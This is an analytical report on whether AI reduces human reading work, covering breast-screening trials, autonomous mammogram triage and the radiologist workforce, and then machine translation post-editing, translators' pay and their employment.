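Hovda and colleagues deliberately set these times high. With the averages Norway recorded, 41 seconds for a reading and 2 minutes 12 seconds for a discussion, the programme would save 68 minutes of reading but spend 83 minutes on discussion, so it would still lose time. If a single arbiter settled each case in a minute or two, the programme would keep most of the saving.

The large increases all come from simulations that ran AI on old scans, so researchers had to guess what an arbiter would have decided about cases that had never gone to arbitration. The Swedish study of AI as a second reader used new scans and found a fall. The threshold for suspicion seems to matter more than the decision to replace a reader. A programme can adjust it, but setting it too high risks missing cancers.

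### A small part of the working week

Radiologists gain little time even when the number of readings halves and arbitration stays the same, because reading screening mammograms is a small part of their job. Hovda and colleagues added up the work at all 16 Norwegian breast centres in 2024. Radiologists there filled up to 70.7 full-time positions and double-read about 247,000 examinations. At a minute per reading, this took 6.5 full-time years of work, or 9 per cent of the total.

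Replacing one of the two readers with AI would cut the share of a radiologist's working time spent reading screening mammograms to 4.5 per cent. In a 35-hour week, a radiologist who now spends a little over three hours on this reading would save about an hour and a half. The rest of the week goes on other work, including patients who come in with symptoms.

At a minute per reading, a radiologist at the top of the European Commission's suggested range, 11,000 readings a year, would spend 183 hours on them, or about five working weeks. A programme that halves its readings may need half as many people on the reading rota, but those people already spend most of their working year on other work.

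Extra follow-up can easily use up the time saved. A woman with a suspicious screening result comes back for further tests, and Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each visit. Dropping one reader saves a minute per woman, so one extra recall for every 60 women cancels the saving. In Norway, that would mean a rise in the recall rate from 3.2 per cent to about 4.9 per cent.

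In MASAI, the AI group had 1.5 more recalls per thousand women than the control group, which is well within that margin and could be due to chance. By the Norwegian time estimates, the extra recalls would take 90 minutes per thousand women, while the reduction in reading would save about 920 minutes. These estimates are rough. Reading may also fill more than 9 per cent of the hours people actually work, because some of the Norwegian positions were vacant.

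Hovda and colleagues also point out that AI creates new work. Radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who are already in short supply, often have to test the software on local scans, connect it to hospital systems and keep checking its quality. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers.

### Scans that nobody reads

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it, which the company describes as a world first for breast imaging. The certificate covers scans the software classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read every other scan. For the first time, a European programme can buy a certified product that takes r below 1 for some of its scans.

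Vara pairs the software with a monitoring system called ATMON. ATMON sets the threshold at each site and tracks changes in the mammography machines, system health, daily performance indicators, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at the site go back to reading every scan. Vara presents this as the human oversight that European law will require.

The published evidence for this use is weaker than the certificate might suggest. Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of it, but PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The scenario in which nobody reads the tagged scans was calculated afterwards. Vara also funded the study, as MedTech Dive noted.

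A Spanish trial called AITIC, which used Transpara, came closer to testing unread scans. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues studied 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, nobody would read the low-risk scans, and two radiologists with AI support would read the others. Every scan also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. This meant that no woman relied on the AI alone and that the trial could compare both strategies on the same scans.

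The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per thousand, according to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer (2026). But recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, and the strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. If Norway's recall rate rose by the same proportion and each reading took a minute, the extra visits would use up about a fifth of the reading time saved. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian simulation with 3D mammograms in which AI could cut human readings by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found.

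Even very wide use would free only a modest number of radiologists. Vara says that it handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. If each now gets two readings and the software cleared 56.7 per cent of screenings, as in PRAIM, radiologists would make about 283,000 fewer readings a month. At 39 seconds per reading, that would save about 3,070 hours, the work of about 29 full-time radiologists based on the working year that Hovda and colleagues use. At a minute per reading, it would save the work of about 45 radiologists.

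Vara's announcements did not mention any programme that had begun to leave scans unread. Its chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", and when they may do so depends on national guidelines. The European Commission's advice to keep two human readers would rule out even the MASAI design. British screening readers also rejected full automation in a survey cited by Sossavi and colleagues, though they favoured letting AI partly replace one of the two readers.

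The monitoring system also limits how far a programme could reduce its staff. If a site had stopped reading 57 per cent of its scans and ATMON then returned it to full double reading with little warning, the number of readings would more than double and the hours would rise by about three quarters. The site would have to move radiologists from other work, bring in help from elsewhere, or let a queue build up until the software was back within its limits.

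## Has AI reduced the demand for radiologists?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an economist who says the United States has about 10 per cent more radiologists than it did then. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI.

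His advice about training was wrong for people who started in 2016. The profession has grown, but AI may still have saved work, because demand for radiologists might have grown even faster without it.

### Jobs, pay and training places

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* puts the number of American radiologist jobs at 28,700 in 2025 and projects growth of 3 per cent, to 29,600, by 2035, the same rate as for all occupations. The Bureau also estimated that there were 31,960 jobs in May 2023, but that estimate has a standard error of about 1,700 and isn't comparable with the 2025 figure, so the difference between them isn't evidence that the number of jobs fell.

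*Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, in Radiology Business, reports that Ajay Malhotra of Yale and his colleagues counted 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, 12 per cent more than in 2010. The population grew almost as fast, so the number per 100,000 Americans rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the profession's main body, reports that the number of radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and that imaging grew faster.

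Pay has risen too. Radiologists earned an average of 520,000 dollars in 2025, according to Mousa, 48 per cent more than in 2015, not adjusted for inflation. A newer survey by Medscape, a medical news site, found an average of 571,000 dollars, up 9 per cent in a year, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Only about 177 radiologists took part. Another survey found a rise of 6.6 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. The official median for May 2025 is lower, at 420,860 dollars.

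When the number of people in a job and their pay both rise, demand has usually risen too, because extra supply alone would push pay down. But the latest pay rise isn't specific to radiology. In the Medscape survey, pay also rose 10 per cent for cardiologists and 8 per cent for anaesthesiologists and orthopaedic specialists.

Vacancies are harder to interpret. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days, according to an analysis by the recruiting site RadBoard that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Those 1,470 posts equal about 5 per cent of the government's count of radiologist jobs and are concentrated in certain states. Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) described the shortage as real but smaller and more local than people had believed.

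*Navigating the Radiologist Shortage*, published by the staffing firm Medicus, gives a median of 188 days to fill a post. If that were typical of the advertised posts, most of them should have been open for more than two months, but only a fifth had. Allegretto's *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* reports vacancy rates at or near record levels, but the survey covers the technologists who take the images rather than the radiologists who read them.

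Some posts are vacant because radiologists are leaving. The ACR's research institute found that the share leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022. In a workforce of 38,306, that means about 960 departures a year instead of 420. Employers would have had to recruit more people even if the number of scans had stayed the same.

Hospitals offered 1,239 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, up from 1,208 in 2025 and 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98 per cent of them, according to AuntMinnie. The total was 1,478 including interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures, but the number of applicants fell, Radiology Business' *News Alert* (2026) reported. Training often takes five or six years, so many of these doctors will qualify in the early 2030s. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that fear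 of AI could put students off and make the shortage worse. If so, forecasts like Hinton's would increase vacancies even if demand for scans did not rise.

### More scans after film

One explanation for the growth is rebound, where higher productivity leads to more demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists became much more productive, but Americans also had many more scans. Mousa argues that demand rose because patients and doctors no longer had to wait as long. After the change, the median time for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 hours to 35 for those admitted to hospital.

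Doctors then ordered more imaging at each visit. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became common. Imaging per insured patient grew by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008 without a matching rise in visits to doctors.

This is good evidence that the amount of imaging can grow a lot after it becomes cheaper and faster. It is weaker evidence that digital reading caused the growth, because scanners also got faster in those years and the national figure has no comparison group of hospitals that kept film. Fear of lawsuits also adds scans. Researchers at the ACR's institute found less CT imaging in states that had reduced doctors' malpractice risk, according to Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology*.

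The evidence that AI itself has increased demand for radiologists' work is weak. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that made imaging cheaper and faster. But Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48 per cent of radiologists used AI at all. Practices also often use it on only a small share of their scans. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have increased imaging anyway.

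### One tool for one finding

A second explanation is that AI tools do too little of the reading. Most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image. A program that finds nodules in a chest CT leaves the radiologist to check the heart, the bones and everything else in the image, so it can save only part of the reading time (t).

American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models, but about 60 per cent of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of imaging. Models are also less accurate outside the hospital that supplied their training data, by as much as 20 percentage points. Among 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 per cent were tested at a single hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a tool that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

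These figures are only a year or two old and explain well why AI had saved so little reading by 2025, but they are a poor guide to the next ten years. Mousa accepts that models trained on many tasks may cover far more findings. Regulatory delay also accounts for part of the present gap, since a company that retrains its model must get it approved again before selling it.

### Who has to sign

Under American rules, a person still reads almost every scan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, divides imaging software into two classes. With assistive tools, a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report. Autonomous tools can be used without a physician, but their makers must show that the software will reject any image it can't handle.

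IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products in the autonomous class. It is only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage, requires two photographs of a set quality, and refers the patient to a specialist if the images are poor.

Payment and insurance reinforce the rule. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance schemes for older people and people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Many malpractice policies now exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one insurer, Berkley, sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR avoids this problem by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes.

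All this keeps the number of human reads per scan (r) at 1 or more, but it doesn't explain why the profession grew. If AI had halved the time each reading takes, hospitals could have met every signature rule with fewer hours of reading. The rules therefore matter most once the software is good enough to work alone.

### When Medicare paid extra for computer help

Payment rules can also encourage the use of a tool that creates work. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising trials, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists 7 dollars more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of American mammograms.

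The software performed poorly in ordinary clinics. Researchers examined 430,000 screening mammograms taken at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancers. The clinics chose whether to adopt it, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways, though Mousa says several other large studies had similar results.

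A later review found that the software increased recalls by 10 per cent without detecting more cancers, whereas a second human reader detected more cancers and slightly reduced recalls. Medicare stopped paying the supplement in 2018, twenty years after the software's approval.

In this case, software meant to help readers increased the total work, because somebody had to consider each mark and each extra biopsy took more medical time. Modern breast-screening AI has a much better record, as the Swedish trial showed, but widespread adoption is still weak evidence that a tool saves time.

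### The rest of the working day

The fourth explanation is that reading images is only part of the job. The 2012 study found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and a larger share supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether colleagues had ordered the right examination. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one or two tasks, doctors spend longer on the others.

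The study is 14 years old and covered staff radiologists at only three hospitals. The share could be far higher for a radiologist who reads scans remotely all day. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the software company Rad AI, used to read between 150 and 200 studies in a night shift, which must have left little time for teaching.

Chang, whose company sells software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, says it saves close to an hour per shift. At his old pace, that would be about 20 seconds per study. This is a vendor's figure and covers only time saved on writing.

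Herpfer's argument also depends on the other tasks being worth expanding. They probably are while departments are short of staff, but if the shortages ended, employers might prefer to hire fewer people.

### Blood clots at one hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines the routine use of an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The study covers 117,063 chest scans and 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that introduced the tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert.

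The total number of scans was 16 per cent higher in the period with AI than in the period before. The average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3. The time from ordering a scan to diagnosis barely changed, from 3.57 hours to 3.72, and patient death rates stayed about the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI made the workflow more productive.

The near-doubling seems less impressive when examined closely. The 16 per cent figure understates the growth in scan volume because it compares totals from periods of unequal length. The period before AI lasted 7.4 years, and the period with it lasted between 2.2 and 5.2 years, depending on the site. Scans per month rose by at least two thirds. Much of that growth began before the tool arrived, with monthly volume rising from about 300 in 2013 to about 900 in 2020.

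The average number of scans per radiologist would have risen sharply even if AI had no effect, because there were so many more scans to read. The number of radiologists signing reports fell from 309 to 187, but a longer period includes more radiologists who join or leave, and the hospitals may have given these scans to a smaller group. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues list changes in staffing as a possible cause.

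The 3.6 hours include the waits for the scan and for a radiologist, so they don't measure reading speed either. Once radiologists had started a draft, they typically finalised it in about 15 minutes. At that rate, 10.4 scans a month take roughly two and a half hours, so even a large reduction in that time would hardly change a radiologist's workload.

Faster triage, one of the suggested benefits, is also unlikely, because for the typical radiologist 99.7 per cent of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan. Time to diagnosis for patients with a clot, who should have gained most from moving up the queue, rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the tool's positive results in the first year and 12 per cent by the second, which could mean either learning or over-reliance.

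The hospitals handled many more scans without longer delays or more deaths, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without AI. The sites started using the tool at different times, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate this by comparing sites that had it with sites still waiting for it. But the three largest sites, which account for 75 per cent of the scans, all started within the first two months, so the comparison will depend heavily on five smaller sites and on the pandemic years.

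### Minutes saved in Beijing

In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed how long 74 junior radiologists at two Beijing hospitals took to draft 185,044 CT reports. Both hospitals introduced AI that finds lung nodules in chest scans and drafts text about them. The radiologists also read scans of other body parts without this help, and the researchers used those reports for comparison.

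The table gives the average drafting time in minutes, adjusted for the radiologists' sex, seniority and experience.

| Hospital and scan | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Anzhen, other | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest | 6.09 | 7.18 | no data |
| Changgung, other | 7.70 | 7.90 | no data |

At Anzhen, chest reports took 28 per cent less time by the second year, while the time for other reports hardly changed. Liu and colleagues estimated the saving at 2.66 minutes per report. At Changgung, chest reports took 0.90 minutes longer relative to the others, but this increase could be due to chance.

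Changgung adopted its system two and a half years later, so we don't know whether it would have caught up. Its radiologists were also less experienced, and Liu and colleagues think they may have needed longer to adapt. But Anzhen had more time to save, since even after two years with AI, its chest reports took longer than Changgung's had without it.

Liu and colleagues calculate that a radiologist who reads more than 50 scans a day would save two hours, but that holds only if all 50 are chest scans. At Anzhen, chest scans made up 46 per cent of the reports studied after the AI arrived, so the saving would be about one hour. A senior radiologist still reviewed every draft, and the study did not time that review.

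If AI eventually cut the time spent on all reading by 28 per cent, and reading takes up 36 per cent of a radiologist's time, it would free about 10 per cent of the working week. The US government projects that the supply of radiologists in 2038 will cover 90 per cent of demand, according to the ACR. A saving of this size would roughly close that gap, provided that faster reading didn't lead doctors to order more scans. To make many radiologists redundant, AI would have to save much more time than it did at Anzhen, or do other parts of the job.

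### Whether other jobs will follow radiology

Critics of the radiology example say it reveals little about AI and work in general, because the supply of radiologists is restricted and patients can't buy a cheaper reading from a machine.

The first part of this objection is only partly right. American hospitals receive public funding for a capped number of training posts, and each hospital decides how to divide the money among specialties. According to the ACR Bulletin, a department approved for more trainees may not get funding for them if its hospital is already over the cap. Even so, the number of radiology training posts rose by about a third between 2010 and 2025.

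A limit on supply could also hide a fall in demand, because employers who were short of radiologists would still hire everyone available. But if demand had fallen, pay should have weakened or vacancies should have disappeared, and neither has happened. The limit does make pay a poor measure of how much demand has grown, because training a radiologist takes years and a small increase in demand can therefore raise pay sharply.

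The second part is much stronger. A hospital that let software report its scans alone would risk losing payment and malpractice insurance, so American hospitals have hardly tested whether they could manage with fewer radiologists. Their experience shows what happens to reviewers when AI assists them but the rules still require their signature. Most translators and programmers aren't protected by such rules.

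Mousa points to content moderation, where machines make 94 per cent of the decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram. Social networks don't need a licensed professional to approve each decision, and a mistake usually costs them far less than a missed tumour costs a hospital.

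## What has machine translation done to the work of translators?

Courts and public offices may require a sworn translator, but ordinary clients can buy machine translation with a careful human check, a quick one, or none.

Translators have worked with machine translation for longer than most professions have worked with comparable tools. Google launched its free translation service in 2006, and neural systems, which write far more fluently, followed in 2016. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) cites the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), an annual poll of the trade, which found that by 2025 more than half of the translation projects at language companies involved machine translation.

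### How post-editing works

Translation software splits a document into segments, usually of one sentence each. If somebody has translated a similar sentence before, the software offers the earlier translation, and a machine translates the rest. The post-editor compares each draft with the original and accepts, corrects or replaces it. They also check that names and technical terms are translated consistently throughout.

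In light post-editing, the aim is a text that readers can understand and that gets the facts right, even if it is clumsy. That may be enough for an internal memo. In full post-editing, the result should be as good as a human translation. The international standard for full post-editing asks for this quality but does not make revision by a second person a key step, as the standard for ordinary translation does, according to Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*

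Both kinds count as review work, although the boundary between review and translation is blurred, since a post-editor who deletes an unusable sentence and writes a new one is translating.

Suppose an agency receives an order for 12,000 words. A translator translates 600 words an hour from scratch or post-edits 1,000, and a reviser reads 3,000. These speeds fall within the ranges that Terribile found typical at one agency. The agency pays 10 cents a word for translation, 6 for post-editing and 3 for revision, which are the average fees that agencies paid Belgian freelancers in Girletti and Lefer's 2024 survey.

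| Workflow | Hours of writing | Hours of checking | Total hours | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from scratch, then revision | 20 | 4 | 24 | €1,560 |
| Post-editing, then revision | 0 | 16 | 16 | €1,080 |
| Post-editing only | 0 | 12 | 12 | €720 |

If a translation agency keeps its reviser, switching to post-editing quadruples the hours spent checking and cuts total human hours by a third. If the agency drops the reviser, checking hours still triple and total hours fall by half.

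The translator's own fee falls from 1,200 euros to 720. The work also takes 40 per cent less time, so hourly earnings stay at 60 euros, but the translator now needs two thirds more orders to earn the same in a year. The 60 euros is too high, because it ignores unpaid time between jobs and the discounts that agencies often take for repeated text.

### How much faster is it?

Terribile analysed the records of TranslateMedia, a translation agency. Between January 2019 and June 2021, its freelancers translated about 66 million words from scratch and post-edited nearly 24 million. The 879 linguists worked in 11 language pairs, mostly on marketing texts. They averaged 66 per cent more words an hour when post-editing than when translating from scratch, or about 40 per cent less time per word.

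Results for individual languages varied widely around the average. Post-editing was 130 per cent faster from English into French but 7 per cent slower into Swedish. For Polish, post-editors were 18 per cent faster across all jobs, but they took 4 per cent longer once Terribile excluded outliers, which included a job recorded at an impossible 9,721 words an hour.

Machine translation probably doesn't account for all of the 66 per cent. TranslateMedia and its clients chose which texts to post-edit, and they tended to pick well-structured, repetitive ones. Revisers also worked 38 per cent faster on post-edited texts, although the agency asked for the same quality and paid them the same. Terribile suggests that these texts may have been better when they reached the revisers, or that some revisers checked them less carefully.

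The agency's software also stopped recording time after two minutes without activity, so it missed longer spells of research. If the 12,000-word order needed five hours of research either way, post-editing would cut the translator's time from 25 hours to 17, a saving of 32 per cent instead of 40.

*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem of easier texts by giving the same English documents to 18 professional translators, three for each of six target languages. They worked from scratch, from a Google Translate draft, or from a draft by mBART-50, a weaker open-source system. The table shows the median gain in speed over translating from scratch.

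| Language | With Google Translate | With mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +119% | +61% |
| Italian | +96% | +95% |
| Arabic | +84% | +10% |
| Ukrainian | +71% | +14% |
| Turkish | +34% | +12% |
| Vietnamese | +32% | +23% |

Post-editing was faster in every language, but for Arabic and Ukrainian almost all the gain depended on having the better system. Sarti and colleagues did not assess the quality of the finished translations. Four of the 18 translators thought post-editing had slowed them down, although the measurements showed otherwise, perhaps because the worst drafts are the easiest to remember.

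Some translators are slower when they edit machine drafts than when they translate from scratch. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes an experiment with a bank's in-house translators in which one was 8 per cent slower with machine drafts. Terribile cites a similar test with 20 linguists at the European Commission's translation service. Their average speeds ranged from 450 to 720 words an hour from scratch and from 410 to 910 with post-editing.

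All these measurements predate ChatGPT. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) reports that language professionals in the 2024 European Language Industry Survey rated AI translations as similar to the best conventional machine translation or slightly worse. Models have improved a great deal since then, so post-editors probably have less to correct now.

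Even a perfect draft takes time to read. Terribile calculates that someone at the fast end of the ordinary range could read the original and the translation at about 9,900 words an hour at most. At that pace, the 12,000-word order would take about an hour and a quarter.

### Pay per word and pay per hour

In the example order, the gain in speed exactly offset the cut in the rate, but it would not in every language. At the Belgian rates and a starting speed of 600 words an hour, the French gain in speed would raise translators' hourly earnings from 60 euros to 83, while the Swedish loss would lower them to 33.

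Some agencies have cut rates so much that faster work is unlikely to make up the difference. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times for *How AI has de-skilled translation* that a big agency used to offer 5 dollars per minute of video and now offers 1.50 for post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator said that agencies in her field had cut the rate per word by about half. With TranslateMedia's average gain in speed, that cut would lower hourly earnings by 17 per cent.

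Other agencies base the fee on how much of the machine's text the post-editor changes, assuming that few changes mean little work. Terribile found no strong correlation between the amount of editing and speed. A post-editor may spend ten minutes checking a legal term and then leave it unchanged. According to *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, an older survey of the research, the number of changes may be a poor measure of effort. If the fee doesn't reflect the effort, the post-editor isn't fully paid for the extra work a bad draft requires.

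An hourly fee puts that cost on the client. Swiss freelancers who billed direct clients by the hour for post-editing charged an average of 94 francs, about the same as for revision. Most Belgian freelancers would prefer to charge by the hour for post-editing, but they get this work mainly from agencies, which usually pay by the word. *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) found that only 21 per cent of the Belgian respondents were satisfied with what they earned from post-editing for agencies.

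Revision rates in Belgium fell between 2018 and 2024 after inflation, but they should have risen if checking were becoming scarce, as Catalini and colleagues predict. Agencies paid about 3 cents a word in both years. Direct clients paid 5 cents in 2018 and 3 in 2024, though only 15 people gave a figure for 2024.

Autor's point about labour supply fits this market better, since most people who can translate can also post-edit. Many experienced translators refuse post-editing work, as did 57 per cent of respondents to a 2022 French survey. But the Financial Times reports that less skilled and experienced people are taking their place, which would help agencies keep rates low.

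### Jobs that never appeared

The number of translators and interpreters in the United States grew steeply until about 2010 and very slowly after that. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, two economic historians at Oxford, tested whether machine translation was responsible by comparing 695 local labour markets. Employment of translators did worse where people used Google Translate more. The result held when they used an instrumental variable to isolate differences in use that should have no other connection with translators' jobs. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more new jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation.

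This is the best evidence that machine translation reduced employment, but 28,000 is a rough figure. Translators sell their work across the country, so when clients in one city start using an app, a translator in another may lose work, and a local comparison can miss that. The figure also includes interpreters, who translate speech.

Earlier reports were more reassuring. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) said that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. But the study behind it, the OECD's *Not lost in translation*, used vacancies from 2015 to 2019. As late as June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that translators had not suffered mass job losses. These reports don't contradict Llanos-Paredes and Frey, because employers can keep advertising jobs while a profession stops growing.

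The newer figures are worse. The Financial Times reports that translators' share of American employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak and that, for the first time, their typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy. These figures leave out freelancers. On large online marketplaces, where many freelancers find work, the number of new translation projects fell by almost 50 per cent in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. That count doesn't show how large the projects were, and some clients may have found translators elsewhere.

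Large public employers are cutting jobs too. Canada's Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, has announced it will lay off a quarter of its workforce by 2030 (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026, *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*).

Even so, the total amount of checking has probably grown. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2024 survey in which British translators said that post-editing made up 23.5 per cent of their work on average. Even if the profession's total hours had fallen by a fifth, post-editing would still take up about 19 of every 100 hours that translators used to work. In Belgium, revision takes up only 16 per cent of the average freelancer's workload. Unless translators used to do far more revision than that, they must have gained more hours of post-editing than they have lost of revision.

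### What translators say in surveys

The British survey covered members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), and ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026) summarises it. The table compares it with four other surveys.

| Where | When | Who answered | Selected answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | June–August 2024 | 176 freelancers | 38% satisfied with their income, 49% dissatisfied | Girletti and Lefer |
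| Switzerland | October 2024–January 2025 | 194 freelancers | 60% satisfied with their income, 27% dissatisfied | Girletti and Lefer |
| United Kingdom | August–September 2024 | 381 ITI members | 25% feel fairly paid for their experience, 66% intend to stay for at least five years | ITI |
| 42 countries (ELIS) | 2025 | 654 freelancers | 57% earn enough from freelancing, 23% are considering leaving | Girletti and Lefer |
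| Quebec | November–December 2025 | 175 complete responses | 29% are thinking of leaving because of AI, 53% are not | Bowker and Rodrigues |

None of these is a random sample of translators. In Quebec, the professional association invited all of its roughly 2,750 members, but only 6 per cent completed the questionnaire, and nearly half of those who described their careers had more than 20 years' experience. People who have lost work may be keener to answer, which would make the trade look worse than it is, but those who have already left are unlikely to answer, which would have the opposite effect. Members of professional associations also tend to charge more than other translators.

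These biases are large enough for two surveys in the same year to disagree. Respondents to the 2024 ELIS, who included 919 freelancers, reported an overall fall in both work and prices for the first time. But about 70 per cent of the 600 respondents to another European survey that year said their rates had risen or stayed the same, and only 35.5 per cent said they had less work. Surveys like these can't establish how many jobs or hours translators have lost.

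The surveys are more useful for showing who is unhappy and why. Belgian and Swiss freelancers complained mainly about low rates. In the British survey, translators who did more post-editing felt less fairly paid and less suited to their work, although translators with few other clients may have to accept more post-editing. Still, 64 per cent of translators in Belgium and 73 per cent in Switzerland were satisfied with their job overall.

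In the Quebec survey, 23 of the 48 respondents in a position to supervise students had become less willing to do so or were no longer willing at all. This could leave fewer experienced checkers later.

### Sentences that nobody checks

Agencies can also save on post-editing by sending only some sentences to a person. Quality estimation software predicts how good a machine translation is without a human translation to compare it with. Sentences that score above the agency's threshold go straight into the finished text, and a post-editor handles the rest. In automatic post-editing, another program corrects the draft first, so that more sentences pass.

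This is the same idea as letting software clear normal mammograms, and it means that humans read each sentence less than once on average. Sarti and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much work it could have saved with the Google Translate of 2021. Translators accepted about 25 per cent of Google's Dutch and Italian sentences unchanged, but only about 3 per cent of the Ukrainian and Vietnamese ones. Even a perfect quality estimator could not have cleared more without letting through sentences that a professional would have changed, though some of those changes may have been matters of taste.

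As with mammograms, the share of hours saved would be smaller than the share of text cleared. Suppose software cleared a quarter of the words in the 12,000-word order, and these easier words would have taken half as long per word to check as the rest. The agency would save about 14 per cent of the post-editor's time, or 1.7 of the 12 hours. Today's drafts are better, so the share that needs no correction is probably higher.

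Scoring sentences one at a time can also miss inconsistencies between them. If a machine translates the same technical term in two ways, each sentence can look correct by itself, and only someone reading the whole document will notice. Some American translators already dislike working on files in which the agency has locked certain sentences, because they can't correct mistakes they see in them.

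It is harder to say how many agencies do this. ATC (2026) reports that almost every language company now uses AI, but how and how much they use it varies widely. The Financial Times has heard that more companies are dropping human post-editing because they are satisfied with the machine translation, but it gives no figure.

The gap between machine translation use and post-editing in the ELIS is a poor guide to how much machine-translated text goes out unchecked. In the 2023 survey, more than 30 per cent of translation businesses used machine translation, while post-editing made up 12 per cent of the services that clients had requested in 2022. These percentages measure different things, and many translators use machine suggestions in work that they sell as ordinary translation.

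### Has cheaper translation created enough new work?

In the example order, post-editing followed by revision cut human hours from 24 to 16. Translators would need 50 per cent more orders to stay as busy as before, or twice as many if the agency dropped the reviser. Fees would fall by 31 per cent with the reviser and 54 per cent without. If agencies passed the whole saving on to clients, demand would have to be moderately responsive to price (an elasticity of about 1) to make up for the lost hours.

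The industry's revenue suggests that the amount of translation has grown. Frey writes that the American translation industry grew from 33.5 billion dollars in 2012 to 37 billion in 2021, although these figures look too large for one country and may be world totals. This growth of 10 per cent was less than inflation, but if the price per word fell, the number of words must have grown by more than revenue did. Most respondents to the European survey had as much work as before, which also suggests that new orders have made up for part of the loss.

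Most of the other evidence suggests they haven't made up for all of it. Half of the companies in the 2025 ELIS said AI had directly harmed their business, because clients were sending out less work or pushing down the price of post-editing. In the British survey, 78 of the 381 respondents mentioned having too little work as a concern. Many translators in Quebec reported losing work to AI.

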